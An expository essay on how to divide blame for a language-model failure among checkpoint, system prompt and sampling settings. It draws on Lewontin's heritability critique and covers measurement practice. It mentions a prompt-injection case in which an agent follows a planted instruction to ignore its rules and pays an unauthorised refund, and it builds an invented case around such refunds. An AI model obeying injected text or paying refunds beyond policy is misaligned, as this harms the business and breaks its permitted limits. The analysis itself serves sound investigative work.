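# Apportioning an AI failure among training, prompt and sampling

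## What is being divided, and among what

When a system that runs on a language model does something it should not, the cause is usually a combination of how developers trained the model, what instructions somebody wrote for it, and how somebody set the parameters that control how it picks its words. Apportioning the failure means stating, as a number, how much of it is due to each of these choices. Engineers want such numbers to decide what to repair. Investigators may need them because different organisations often make the choices, as when a laboratory trains the model and one of its customers writes the instructions.

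Three families of methods produce the numbers used to apportion a failure: variance decomposition, Shapley values, and graded measures of counterfactual responsibility. Methods from different families can give different figures for the same failure, even when applied correctly, because they divide different quantities.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a typical failure in which a customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules, then issues a refund it should not have. Shah divides the blame among the steps of that run, such as looking up the order, deciding on the refund and paying it. One can also divide the blame among training, prompt and sampling, which people chose before the run began.

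### From training to a single output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the many numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a smaller amount of selected material, such as sample conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one point in training, and a company replaces the checkpoint when it moves to a new version of a model.

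The checkpoint then receives text. Some of it is the system prompt, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as a way to give the model context and instructions, such as a goal or a role. The rest is what the user typed and, in longer tasks, what the model's tools returned.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model generates text. The neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

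Sampling settings are the parameters chosen for this process. The best known is temperature, which concentrates probability on the few most likely tokens when it is low and spreads it towards unlikely ones when it is high. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, shorten the list of candidates. According to Anthropic's reference page *Create a Message*, top-k restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches p.

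The random draw is something else. Chatzi and colleagues write the sampler as a function of two inputs, the distribution D and a set of noise values U. Each token gets its own random number, the sampler adds that number to the logarithm of the token's probability, and the highest total wins:

chosen token = the t that maximises log D(t) + U(t)

If token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, the noise U puts B ahead of A in 40% of draws. Training, prompt and temperature all affect the distribution D, while top-k and top-p limit which tokens compete, but none of them affects U. So although someone chose a temperature of 1.0 or left a default in place, nobody chose the noise that put B ahead of A in a particular draw.

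Researchers can also separate the two in practice. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) produces altered versions of student writing by replaying the noise behind the original text under a changed prompt. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the random number generator's seed is not enough, because the changed text may have a different number of tokens.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness from a run, but not all. Anthropic warns that results at 0 "will not be fully deterministic". Shah attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to computations that vary with the number of requests a server handles together. Shah reports that a single model on a local machine with a fixed seed reproduces its runs exactly.

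It is often harder to tell who chose the sampling setting than who chose the prompt. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, looked up default temperatures in July 2026 and found 0.6 in the files of one Llama model, 0.8 in llama.cpp (a popular program for running models locally) and 1.0 in the documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator who never sets a temperature still runs the model at a default like these. Some vendors don't let the operator choose, and Shah notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature at all.

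### An invented case: the refund assistant

A retailer runs an assistant that answers customers and is supposed to pay only the refunds that company policy allows. In one week the retailer moves it to a new checkpoint (T, for training), rewrites the system prompt (P) and raises the temperature (S, for sampling). Unauthorised refunds become common. An investigator takes one customer complaint, runs it many times under each of the eight combinations of old and new settings, and counts the failures. The example and its figures are fictitious, and real figures would have margins of error.

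| Changed | Checkpoint | System prompt | Temperature | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | old | old | old | 2% |
| T | new | old | old | 8% |
| P | old | new | old | 2% |
| S | old | old | higher | 2% |
| T and P | new | new | old | 44% |
| T and S | new | old | higher | 14% |
| P and S | old | new | higher | 2% |
| T, P and S | new | new | higher | 62% |

Each of the three changes is a factor, meaning something people could have set differently and that may have affected the failure. The failure rate is the share of runs that fail when one combination of factors is run repeatedly. A response table, like the one above, lists the failure rate for every combination.

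The random draw has no column because the failure rate already averages over it. With everything new, 62% of the runs fail, and the other 38% differ from them only in the random draw. Real systems also fail on some runs and not others. For Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small Google model, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, and warns that testing with few repetitions substantially underestimates the risk.

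Measuring a factor's effect also requires a reference setting to compare with its actual setting. In the refund case, the reference is always the old version. The investigator could just as well compare the new prompt with no prompt, or with the prompt a careful author would have written. Either choice would require new runs and could give the prompt a larger or smaller effect.

A single change can also alter more than one factor. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits the "effort" parameter, which controls how deeply the model reasons, runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but at medium effort on Opus 5.5. A company that leaves the parameter out and edits only the model's name in its code therefore changes both the model and the effort level. An investigator would be wrong to attribute the whole difference in behavior to training.

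### Interaction

With the old checkpoint, the failure rate is 2% under either prompt and at either temperature. With the new checkpoint and the old temperature, the new prompt raises the rate by 36 points, from 8% to 44%. A possible explanation is that the new prompt instructs the assistant to settle complaints in a single reply, and only the new checkpoint, after fine-tuning that rewarded close obedience to instructions, settles them by paying. Whatever the mechanism, this is an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. The higher temperature also interacts with the other factors, adding nothing with the old checkpoint, 6 points with the new checkpoint and old prompt, and 18 points with the new checkpoint and new prompt.

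Factors that don't interact are additive, meaning that each contributes the same number of points regardless of the others and their effects sum. In an additive table, the new prompt would add the same amount in every row, either 36 points or nothing. The investigator could read off one number per factor, with little room for dispute about how to divide the failure.

Whether effects add up can depend on the scale. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) independently varied 12 features of a model's situation, including instructions in the system prompt. They collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models and measured how often each model did something unsanctioned. Their formula adds up the effects on the scale of log-odds, where the odds are the chance of the behaviour divided by the chance of its absence. On that scale,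 going from 1% to 2% is about the same size of step as going from 33% to 50%, since each roughly doubles the odds. Factors that are additive in log-odds will therefore appear to interact when their effects are measured in percentage points. Changing the scale cannot remove the interaction in the refund table, because the new prompt makes no difference with the old checkpoint and a large difference with the new one, and a difference of zero stays zero on any scale.

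The refund figures are exaggerated for clarity, but researchers have found interactions of this sort in real models. La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 for thirteen open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Six lost between 17 and 38 points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. The clearest evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B, which share their pretraining and differ only in later training. Llama lost 38 points and Hermes lost 19, so here the effect of a sampling setting depends on fine-tuning. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, but reproduced the collapse for Llama-3.1-8B in different software.

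The evidence on prompts is weaker. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), more detailed system prompts generally helped the larger Qwen models write code and hurt the smallest, at least when the prompt contained no worked examples. But those models differ in size as well as training, and most of the differences in that condition were not statistically significant. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) tests several models on every combination of four prompts and six temperatures. No prompt was best for every model, and Ministral-8B got worse above a temperature of 1.1, where others held up better. With about 100 problems per combination, accuracy differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

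### Four meanings of "how much was due to the prompt?"

Suppose an auditor has the log of one unauthorised refund and wants to know how much of that event was due to the new prompt. The response table gives a failure rate of 14% for the old prompt with the other two changes in place, so some runs would have failed anyway. Whether this run is one of them depends on its noise, which the table doesn't show. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes an intervention's general effect from how a given sentence would have read under that intervention with the same noise. The family of methods for a single failed run is called graded counterfactual responsibility, and it includes the degree of responsibility and the probability of necessity.

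The retailer's management is probably asking about the failure rate, which rose from 2% to 62%, rather than about any particular refund. It wants the rise divided among the three changes so that the shares add up to exactly 60 points. Shapley values give such a split, although some critics, arguing from genetics, hold that a rise has no true division when its causes interact.

On a third reading, the question is how much of the variation in failure rate across a set of conditions goes with the prompt. Variance decomposition measures this share, and the result depends heavily on which conditions are in the set. For example, in a different task, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how long a row of identical items a model can count correctly, for 16 models and 11 ways of writing the row. The choice of model accounted for 77% of the variance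 (with a wide margin, 50 to 88%) and the way of writing the row for 6%. Among six models of more similar ability, the figures were 39% and 30%. The way of writing the row accounted for a larger share because the models differed less. In the refund case, an investigator who looked only at conditions with the old checkpoint would find a 2% failure rate in all of them and have no variation to divide.

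Or the person asking may want to know what a repair would achieve. The answer is already in the table, so no method is needed. Starting from 62%, restoring the old prompt lowers the failure rate to 14%, restoring the old temperature lowers it to 44%, and restoring the old checkpoint lowers it to 2%. These drops are not shares of the 60-point rise, because restoring the checkpoint alone removes all 60 points and restoring the prompt alone removes 48. A retailer that wants to keep the new checkpoint for other reasons can restore both the prompt and the temperature and get 8%. If it would rather add a sentence to the new prompt that forbids refunds without approval, it will have to run the assistant again and count the failures, because the table has no row for that change.

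## Whether the question has an answer when causes interact

The argument that nobody can divide an outcome among interacting causes comes from human genetics, where people have long wanted to know how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. The standard source is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's short paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), first published in 1974. Lewontin objected to how people used heritability, the proportion of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

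In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from the high heritability of IQ among white people that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans was largely genetic. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, recount Lewontin's 1970 reply, which used an example from plants. Each of two populations is so inbred that it has no genetic variation, but the two differ genetically from each other. Heritability is zero in both, because every difference between plants of the same population comes from the environment. The difference between the two averages is still entirely genetic.

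The same thing could happen with AI systems. Suppose two retailers use the same wide range of prompts, but one runs only checkpoint A and the other only checkpoint B. All the variation in failure rate within each company comes from the prompts, but the gap between the companies comes from the checkpoints.

In 1974, Lewontin claimed more generally that when causes interact, the question of how much each contributed to an individual outcome has no answer, and that the statistics people use instead measure something else.

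### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin first distinguishes between telling alternative causes apart and analysing joint causes. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's disorder comes from two copies of a rare harmful gene or from a combination of common genes and environment. In principle each patient belongs to one group or the other, and knowing which can affect the treatment and the estimated risk for future children. An investigator of AI failures faces the same kind of problem if some refunds went out because the model requested them and others because faulty payment software paid them without a request. She can count the refunds of each kind and work out what percentage came from each cause.

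Genes and environment are joint causes of height. Everyone's height comes from both, so nobody's height comes from genes alone. Lewontin thinks the old quarrel over "nature versus nurture" arose because people treated joint causes as alternatives. The refund assistant's checkpoint and prompt are also joint causes, since every refund the model requests comes from some checkpoint processing some prompt.

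If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It would be just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

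### From one person's height to the variation in a population

Geneticists who accept this about individuals usually turn to the analysis of variance. They then ask why a person's height differs from the population average, rather than how much of the height is due to genes. They attribute part of the deviation to the person's genetic makeup, based on the average height of everyone who shares it, and part to the environment in the same way. They attribute a third part to the interaction between the two and treat the rest as random. Lewontin objects that researchers have changed the subject "almost without noticing it", because the causes of a height differ from the causes of a deviation from an average.

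The method measures the effect of the environment in units of height, so a small figure could mean that the environment hardly varied, or that it varied a lot and these genotypes didn't respond. Anyone who wants to improve the environment needs to know which.

Another is that the averages depend on who and what happens to be in the population. To show why this matters, Lewontin uses the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. It is the geneticist's counterpart of the response table. Here is an invented one for two strains of a plant:

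| Strain | Height at 10 °C | Height at 20 °C | Height at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cm | 50 cm | 60 cm |
| B | 20 cm | 50 cm | 80 cm |

On a graph, these are two rising lines that cross at 20 °C. A researcher in a cold valley finds that strain A is clearly taller, while one in a hot valley finds that strain B is. Someone who grows both strains equally at all three temperatures gets an average of 50 cm for each and may report that the strain has no overall effect, although it makes a 20 cm difference at two of the three temperatures.

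Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation. If most plants grow at close to 20 °C, nearly all are about 50 cm tall. If a gardener then moves them to a greenhouse at exactly 30 °C, the temperature no longer varies, but half the plants grow to 60 cm and half to 80 cm. Lewontin makes this point against Jensen, who had explained genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were held constant.

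Real organisms also show crossing lines. Lewontin plots older data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. A few types survived poorly at every temperature, but most of the lines cross. Shen and Feldman describe a later experiment in which Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta raised several strains of fly at different temperatures, counted their bristles, and again found that the strains responded differently to temperature.

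### When the lines are parallel

Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the lines are parallel. The difference between strains is then the same at every temperature, so it doesn't matter which temperatures the researcher sampled. The effects are additive, and the analysis of variance describes more than the population studied. Lewontin suspects this is why researchers so often assume additivity, and he criticises four ways they justify it.

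Lewontin calls it a prejudice to argue that we should accept additivity, as the simplest hypothesis, until evidence turns up against it. He points out that in a system that changes over time, the separate effects of the forces may be large at first, but interactions predominate as the system approaches equilibrium.

Others defend additivity as a first approximation, comparing it to a straight line that approximates a curve near the point where they touch. This analogy supports additivity only for small changes in the causes.

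Researchers may also run an analysis of variance, find little interaction, and conclude that they were right to assume additivity. Lewontin replies that interaction is usually hard to see when the range of conditions is narrow. Likewise, if La Rosa's temperature experiment had included only the seven language models that lost the least accuracy, it would have shown much less interaction between model and temperature.

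The fourth route is to assume additivity because it suits the conclusion. Lewontin's example is Jensen's graph of IQ against environmental richness, in which the lines for different genotypes never cross. Lewontin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for it.

Interactions may still be small in a particular case, but anyone who assumes so needs to justify it. For an AI system, they can usually check by running the different combinations of training, prompt and sampling.

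### Why physicists can divide an acceleration

Physicists routinely divide an effect among causes that act jointly, so joint action alone does not prevent such a division. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 2010) discusses the contrast between effects that can be divided this way and effects that cannot. In classical physics, it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force from mass, another gives the electrical force from charge, and the two forces add. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, together they accelerate it by 5, of which 3 are due to gravity.

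Jane's height depends on both her genes and her environment. If either were missing, there would be no Jane to measure, so the two factors don't have separate amounts of height to add up.

We can still ask which factor made the larger difference if we specify the alternatives. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reads Sober as proposing to do this even for a single plant. We would list the other seeds and fertilisers the plant might have had, work out how tall it would have grown with each combination, and see whether height varies more with the seed or with the fertiliser. The result depends on which alternatives we list.

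Jane's case also shows that "interact" can mean two things. Neither cause may produce anything without the other, or their effects may not add up over the range of settings that someone wants to compare. Lewontin speaks of causes that interact "in any generally accepted meaning of the word", which covers both, but only the second creates a problem for the refund investigator.

An invented table of corn heights in Northcott's paper shows the difference. A cheap strain grows to 75 cm with the weakest fertiliser and 135 cm with the best, while an expensive strain grows to 85 cm and 145 cm. The better fertiliser adds 60 cm to either strain, and the better strain adds 10 cm with either fertiliser, so the effects are additive even though no corn grows without both seed and soil. The 70 cm difference between the best and worst combinations therefore divides unambiguously into 60 cm from the fertiliser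 and 10 cm from the strain, but nobody can divide the whole 145 cm between genes and environment.

In the refund case, the retailer wants to explain why the failure rate rose 60 points from the old settings to 62% under the new ones, not how much of the 62% is due to having a model at all. A model and a prompt depend on each other, as seed and soil do, but the rise could still be divided between them if the effects of changing each setting added together, which in the table they do not.

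### Shares and differences

Northcott accepts much of Lewontin's case against the analysis of variance, but he thinks that a better measure is available. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance), defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level we compare it with, and W is the set of background conditions, which stay the same on both sides, as in a controlled experiment. In the refund case, the new prompt has a strength of 62 − 14 = 48 points when the background is the new checkpoint and the higher temperature.

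By this definition, a cause has a separate strength for each combination of comparison and background, which Northcott regards as an advantage. He imagines a farmer who can afford to improve either the mix of fertilisers on her land or the mix of plant breeds. If the fertiliser on offer would raise the average height by 7.5 units and the breeds would raise it by 2.5, she should buy the fertiliser. If a different fertiliser would add 3 units and different breeds 5, she should buy the breeds. An analysis of variance on her present field gives the same result in both cases, because it doesn't take into account what she could buy.

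The problem is worse when the causes in the table interact. In Northcott's 2006 example, a farmer gets 4 units per plant from an old strain in an old greenhouse. A new greenhouse alone would give her 6 and a new strain alone 8, but the two together would give only 2. She can afford only one of them, so she should buy the strain. But the analysis of variance averages over the whole table, including the combination she cannot afford. Because of that combination, the old and new strains both average 5, so the strain appears to have no effect and the greenhouse comes out as the stronger cause. Northcott concedes that no sensible biologist would act on this result.

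Northcott also objects that the method measures the wrong quantity for most purposes. It tracks how much the outcome varies, whereas people usually want to know how high or low it is. A supplier whose customer needs plants of uniform height would care about variation, but most farmers want tall plants.

He then rejects the standard view that responsibility cannot be assigned in an individual case. For example, a single plant's fertiliser might have made a difference of 30 units compared with an average fertiliser, and its breed a difference of 5 units compared with a normal breed. He adds that no single apportionment is correct, because the figures change with the comparison.

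Northcott is right that these figures make sense for an individual plant, but they are not shares. The shares of everything that contributed to a whole add up to that whole, whereas a difference made is a comparison between two outcomes, and several differences can overlap. In Northcott's corn example, the plant is 145 cm tall. Its genes made a difference of 145 cm compared with no genes at all, and its environment also made a difference of 145 cm compared with an environment in which nothing grows. Northcott sees no paradox, since the two causes together also make a difference of only 145 cm. That is correct for differences, but two shares of 145 cm would add up to 290 cm, twice the plant's height.

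The refund table gives each change two differences, depending on whether the investigator introduces it into the old system or takes it out of the new one:

| Change | Points added to the old system | Points removed from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (T) | 6 | 60 |
| Prompt (P) | 0 | 48 |
| Temperature (S) | 0 | 18 |
| Sum | 6 | 126 |

Neither column adds up to the 60-point rise. If the effects were additive, the columns would be identical and each would sum to 60, so each change's effect would also be its share of the rise. But the changes introduced one at a time account for only 6 points, and the other 54 appear only when changes are combined. Both the prompt's author and the retailer would be right if the author said that the new prompt did no harm to the old system and the retailer said that the old prompt would have prevented most of the failures.

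How much difference a cause makes also depends on what would have happened otherwise, as in an example that Northcott takes from Sober. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands by with a revolver. Holmes's shot made all the difference if nobody would have fired otherwise, but none if Watson would have fired in his place. Similarly, how much difference the new prompt made depends on the reference setting it is compared with.

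### What the defenders of heritability get right

Most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the consensus is that heritability figures mislead people about the genetic causes of human traits. The entry also lists dissenters. Neven Sesardic defends heritability analysis outright and accuses its critics of accepting weak arguments too readily. Omri Tal offers a more modest defence, based on probability, that includes cases where genes and environment interact. Kate Lynch and Pierrick Bourrat defend a causal reading of the figures.

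Part of the dispute is empirical. Evolutionary biologists often assume that interactions between genes and environment are small, and Lewontin's followers deny that they are. Experiments can settle this, according to the encyclopedia, which cites a long-running study in which the psychologists Caspi and Moffitt found such an interaction in antisocial behaviour. A finding like that applies to only one trait, so it can't settle the dispute for all traits.

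The defenders have a stronger case when they explain what a heritability figure is for. Lewontin ended his paper by calling the quantities "useless". Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thinks this was a mistake. He agrees that people who hear that genes account for some percentage of depression wrongly take it as a fact about the nature of depression. But he thinks the percentage is meaningful, and may be useful, as a description of a particular population at a particular time. Animal breeders, for example, use heritability to predict how far a trait will shift if they breed from selected animals. Lewontin himself accepted this as a legitimate use of the method, though he didn't think it mattered much for humans.

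In *Heritability, causal influence and locality* (2019), Bourrat agrees that a heritability figure from one population may not hold in another. He explains that populations can differ in how common each value of the cause is, and that the relationship between cause and effect can change with the value of the cause or with the background. Other causal claims have the same limits. Striking a match lights it only where there is oxygen, and we still say that striking it was the cause. Bourrat argues that if dependence on circumstances ruled out causal claims, we would have to reject most of those made in sciences such as biology.

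Bourrat's own method measures how much control a factor gives over an outcome within a stated population. In his invented example about skin cancer, both genotype and the level of ultraviolet light affect the risk. He calculates how much information about the risk one would gain by setting each factor, and gets 0.81 bits for genotype and 1 bit for ultraviolet light, so the light has the wider influence. But he assumes that the four genotypes are equally common and that the four light levels are too, and the ranking could change with other proportions.

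I take the defenders' result to mean that an AI investigator can legitimately report a percentage of variation if they also describe the conditions under which it was measured. Neither Freese nor Bourrat claims that such a percentage applies to a single case.

### Copying a checkpoint

Lewontin concedes that his preferred alternative, the norm of reaction, can't be measured for complex human traits, because nobody can try the same genotype in a variety of environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment that does this with two students, one 6'2" and the other 4'2". We clone both, raise each clone in the other student's environment, and compare the heights. If the clones match their originals, the difference came from genes, and if the heights are reversed, it came from the environment.

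With language models this is an ordinary experiment. An engineer can run a copy of a checkpoint under another system's prompt and temperature, and repeat the run a thousand times. The refund investigator did this for eight combinations, so she has the table Lewontin wanted, which geneticists can get for flies and plants but not for people.

Experiments also remove a confusion in observational data, where the effects of a trait are mixed with the effects of how people respond to it. Lewontin describes a case in which a gene affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the discrimination lowers income. A statistical analysis would find that economic success is heritable, even though discrimination causes the difference in income. Something similar can happen in the logs of deployed AI systems. If companies allow only their most capable checkpoint to issue refunds, that checkpoint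 will have the most unauthorised refunds on record, even if it is the most careful. An investigator who assigns the permissions herself can separate their effect from the checkpoint's.

Several things limit what she can find out. The vendor may have withdrawn the old checkpoint. To learn which part of the training mattered, she may need someone to train another model. The range of prompts a retailer could have written is also unlimited, much as geneticists have no clear idea of the full range of environments that matter for human behaviour. Northcott adds that a norm of reaction holds only for the background conditions under which it was measured. The refund table comes from one customer complaint, and another might give different rates.

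More runs can fill many of these gaps in knowledge, but they won't determine each cause's share of the failure. Even if the investigator knew all eight failure rates exactly, 54 points would still arise only from combinations of changes, and the rates don't determine how to divide those points among training, prompt and sampling. She can adopt a rule for dividing them, such as the Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes, but she has to justify the rule on grounds other than the failure rates.

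Apportioning blame for a single run is no easier. An investigator who replays a failed run with the same noise under other settings, as Chatzi and colleagues propose for generated text, might learn something that no geneticist could learn about a person. Suppose the refund goes out with the new checkpoint and the new prompt, but not if she restores the old version of either one. Then she knows that this refund needed both changes, but calling it 50% the prompt's fault would be meaningless, because neither change would have caused it alone.

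### Which of the four questions survive

A question about a repair, such as "What would happen if we restored the old prompt?", still has an answer when causes interact. The answer is a difference in outcome, which Northcott's formula gives once the investigator has named the replacement and the settings that stay in place. Because of the interaction, the answer depends on those settings, but each answer is a fact about the system.

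The question about variation has a correct answer when it is asked about a stated set of conditions, as in "Across these deployments, how much of the variation in failure rate goes with the prompt?" Lewontin's objection applies only when someone extends that answer to other deployments or to an individual failure.

If the effects were additive, anyone could read each change's share of the rise from 2% to 62% off the table. Here they interact. The investigator can still produce shares that sum to 60 points, but they depend partly on the rule she chose, so she should name the rule when she reports them.

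When causes interact, the question of what share of one unauthorised refund each cause produced has no answer. Other questions about the same refund do. An investigator can ask whether it would have happened without the new prompt, how probable that is if nobody can replay the run, or how many other things would have had to change before the prompt alone decided the outcome. The answers can be numbers between 0 and 1, which can look like percentages of blame. But the numbers for the checkpoint, the prompt and the temperature need not add up to 1, and an investigator who rescales them until they do is again dividing a joint effect into shares.

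## Measuring failure rates under changed prompts and sampling settings

The eight failure rates in the refund example were given, but a real investigator has to measure them. She defines the failure, lists the factors, chooses a reference setting for each, and runs every combination enough times to estimate its failure rate reliably. She can do this for prompts, sampling settings and any checkpoints the vendor still offers, but finding out which part of the training mattered requires retraining.

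### Defining the failure

The definition of failure has to let someone classify each run as failed or not without knowing its settings. For the refund assistant, a failure could be any run in which the payment log contains a refund that the written policy doesn't allow, which a short program can check. The investigator should decide in advance how to classify awkward cases, such as runs that crash halfway or in which the assistant promises a refund but never pays it. If the new prompt causes more crashes and she discards the crashed runs, she may distort the failure rate for that prompt but not for the others.

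Programs can't reliably detect some failures, such as rudeness or a misleading answer, so researchers often have a second language model, called a judge, read the transcript and decide whether the failure occurred. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judges a description of one specific act, for example suppressing a particular message, instead of a general definition of unsanctioned behaviour. They revised the instructions until the judges rarely disagreed with the human authors.

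### Factors and their reference settings

The list of factors should start with everything that changed before the failures began, including details nobody thought of as a choice. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions, or changing the position of the correct one, shifted scores by more than 5 points in most cases, while moving the instruction from after a maths question to before it shifted them by less than 2. The investigator can't vary every factor, so she holds the rest fixed and records their values.

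Some models don't allow changes to sampling settings such as temperature. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error returned when a request set the temperature to 0.2 on a model that accepted only the default of 1. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many vendors' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and requests that include them go through with those settings ignored. This is worse for an investigator than an error, because she could run a thousand requests at each of two temperatures, find the same failure rate, and conclude that temperature doesn't matter when it never changed. With such models, she may have to vary the effort level instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort levels, from low to max.

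Each factor needs a reference setting. The previous version is the natural choice when a system used to work, because the retailer wants to know what its own changes did. It doesn't help with a system that failed in its first week, and comparing a new prompt with a bad old one can make the new one look harmless.

The vendor's default suits a dispute between vendor and customer because it separates what the customer chose from what the vendor supplied. A model's files and the program that runs it can have different defaults, so the investigator needs a rule for choosing between them. Zhu and colleagues used the values each model's publisher recommended on a stated date. If a model had no recommended values, they used those for the model it was built from, and if that model had none either, they used the software's defaults.

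Using a blank prompt as the baseline avoids arguments about what a good prompt would contain, but few companies would deploy an assistant without a system prompt. The refund assistant might not know the refund policy at all without one, so even a careless prompt could look like an improvement.

The wording of the instruction being tested also affects the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models for medical, legal and salary advice, with and without a cue to the user's race (a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement). They measured how far each cue shifted the answers from those given without a cue. For the same racial group, the shifts from different kinds of cue correlated at only about 0.66, while the shifts for Black and White users under the same kind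 of cue correlated at about 0.98. The measured gap between the groups changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the cue. An investigator can learn what one particular prompt did by testing only that prompt, but to say what telling the assistant to work quickly does in general, she should try several wordings of the instruction.

She should also fix the references before she sees any failure rates, or she could pick whichever one suits her client.

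### Combinations and repetitions

Changing one factor at a time from the old system would take four combinations instead of eight, but it would miss 54 of the 60 points. The number of combinations doubles with each added two-setting factor. The 12 factors in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues have between two and eight settings each, giving over 7 million combinations, so they drew the settings at random and fitted their log-odds formula to the results. Because the formula adds up the factors' effects, it measures averages and can't reveal interactions.

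It helps to interleave the runs of the eight combinations. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may silently put a new checkpoint behind the same model name. If that happened between testing the old prompt and the new one, the investigator would wrongly attribute the new checkpoint's effect to the prompt.

The random draw gives every measured rate a margin of error. For a failure rate p measured in n independent runs, the margin is roughly

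1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of such measurements fall within it of the true rate. With p = 0.62 and n = 1,000 this comes to 0.03, or 3 points. A hundred runs would give a margin of almost 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so getting it down to 1 point would take about 9,000.

Low failure rates need particular care to measure. At 1,000 runs, a rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, nearly half the rate itself. An assistant that fails 2% of the time also has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs.

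Zhu and colleagues turn the calculation round to find the number of runs N for a desired margin ε:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and s is the standard deviation of a single result, a measure of its typical distance from the average. For a run that either fails or doesn't, s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 62%, s is 0.485, and a margin of 0.03 requires 1,006 runs. Nobody knows s beforehand, so they suggest estimating it from a first batch of runs, calculating N, adding the missing runs and repeating until there are enough. For their own benchmarks, N ranged from 14 to 116 complete passes, depending on the model and the questions.

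### Why a replay can differ from the original

At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the remaining variation comes from how the computer calculates the probabilities. The computer rounds as it adds, so the order of addition can change the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

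A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. The probabilities it computes for one customer therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change in their probabilities can reverse their order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After that token, the model is continuing a different text in each run.

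Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

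Hardware and batch size can also affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 configurations that differed in batch size and in the type and number of graphics processors. On a competition maths test, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the configurations with numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, and zero with a 32-bit format. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. Two models that don't write long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points.

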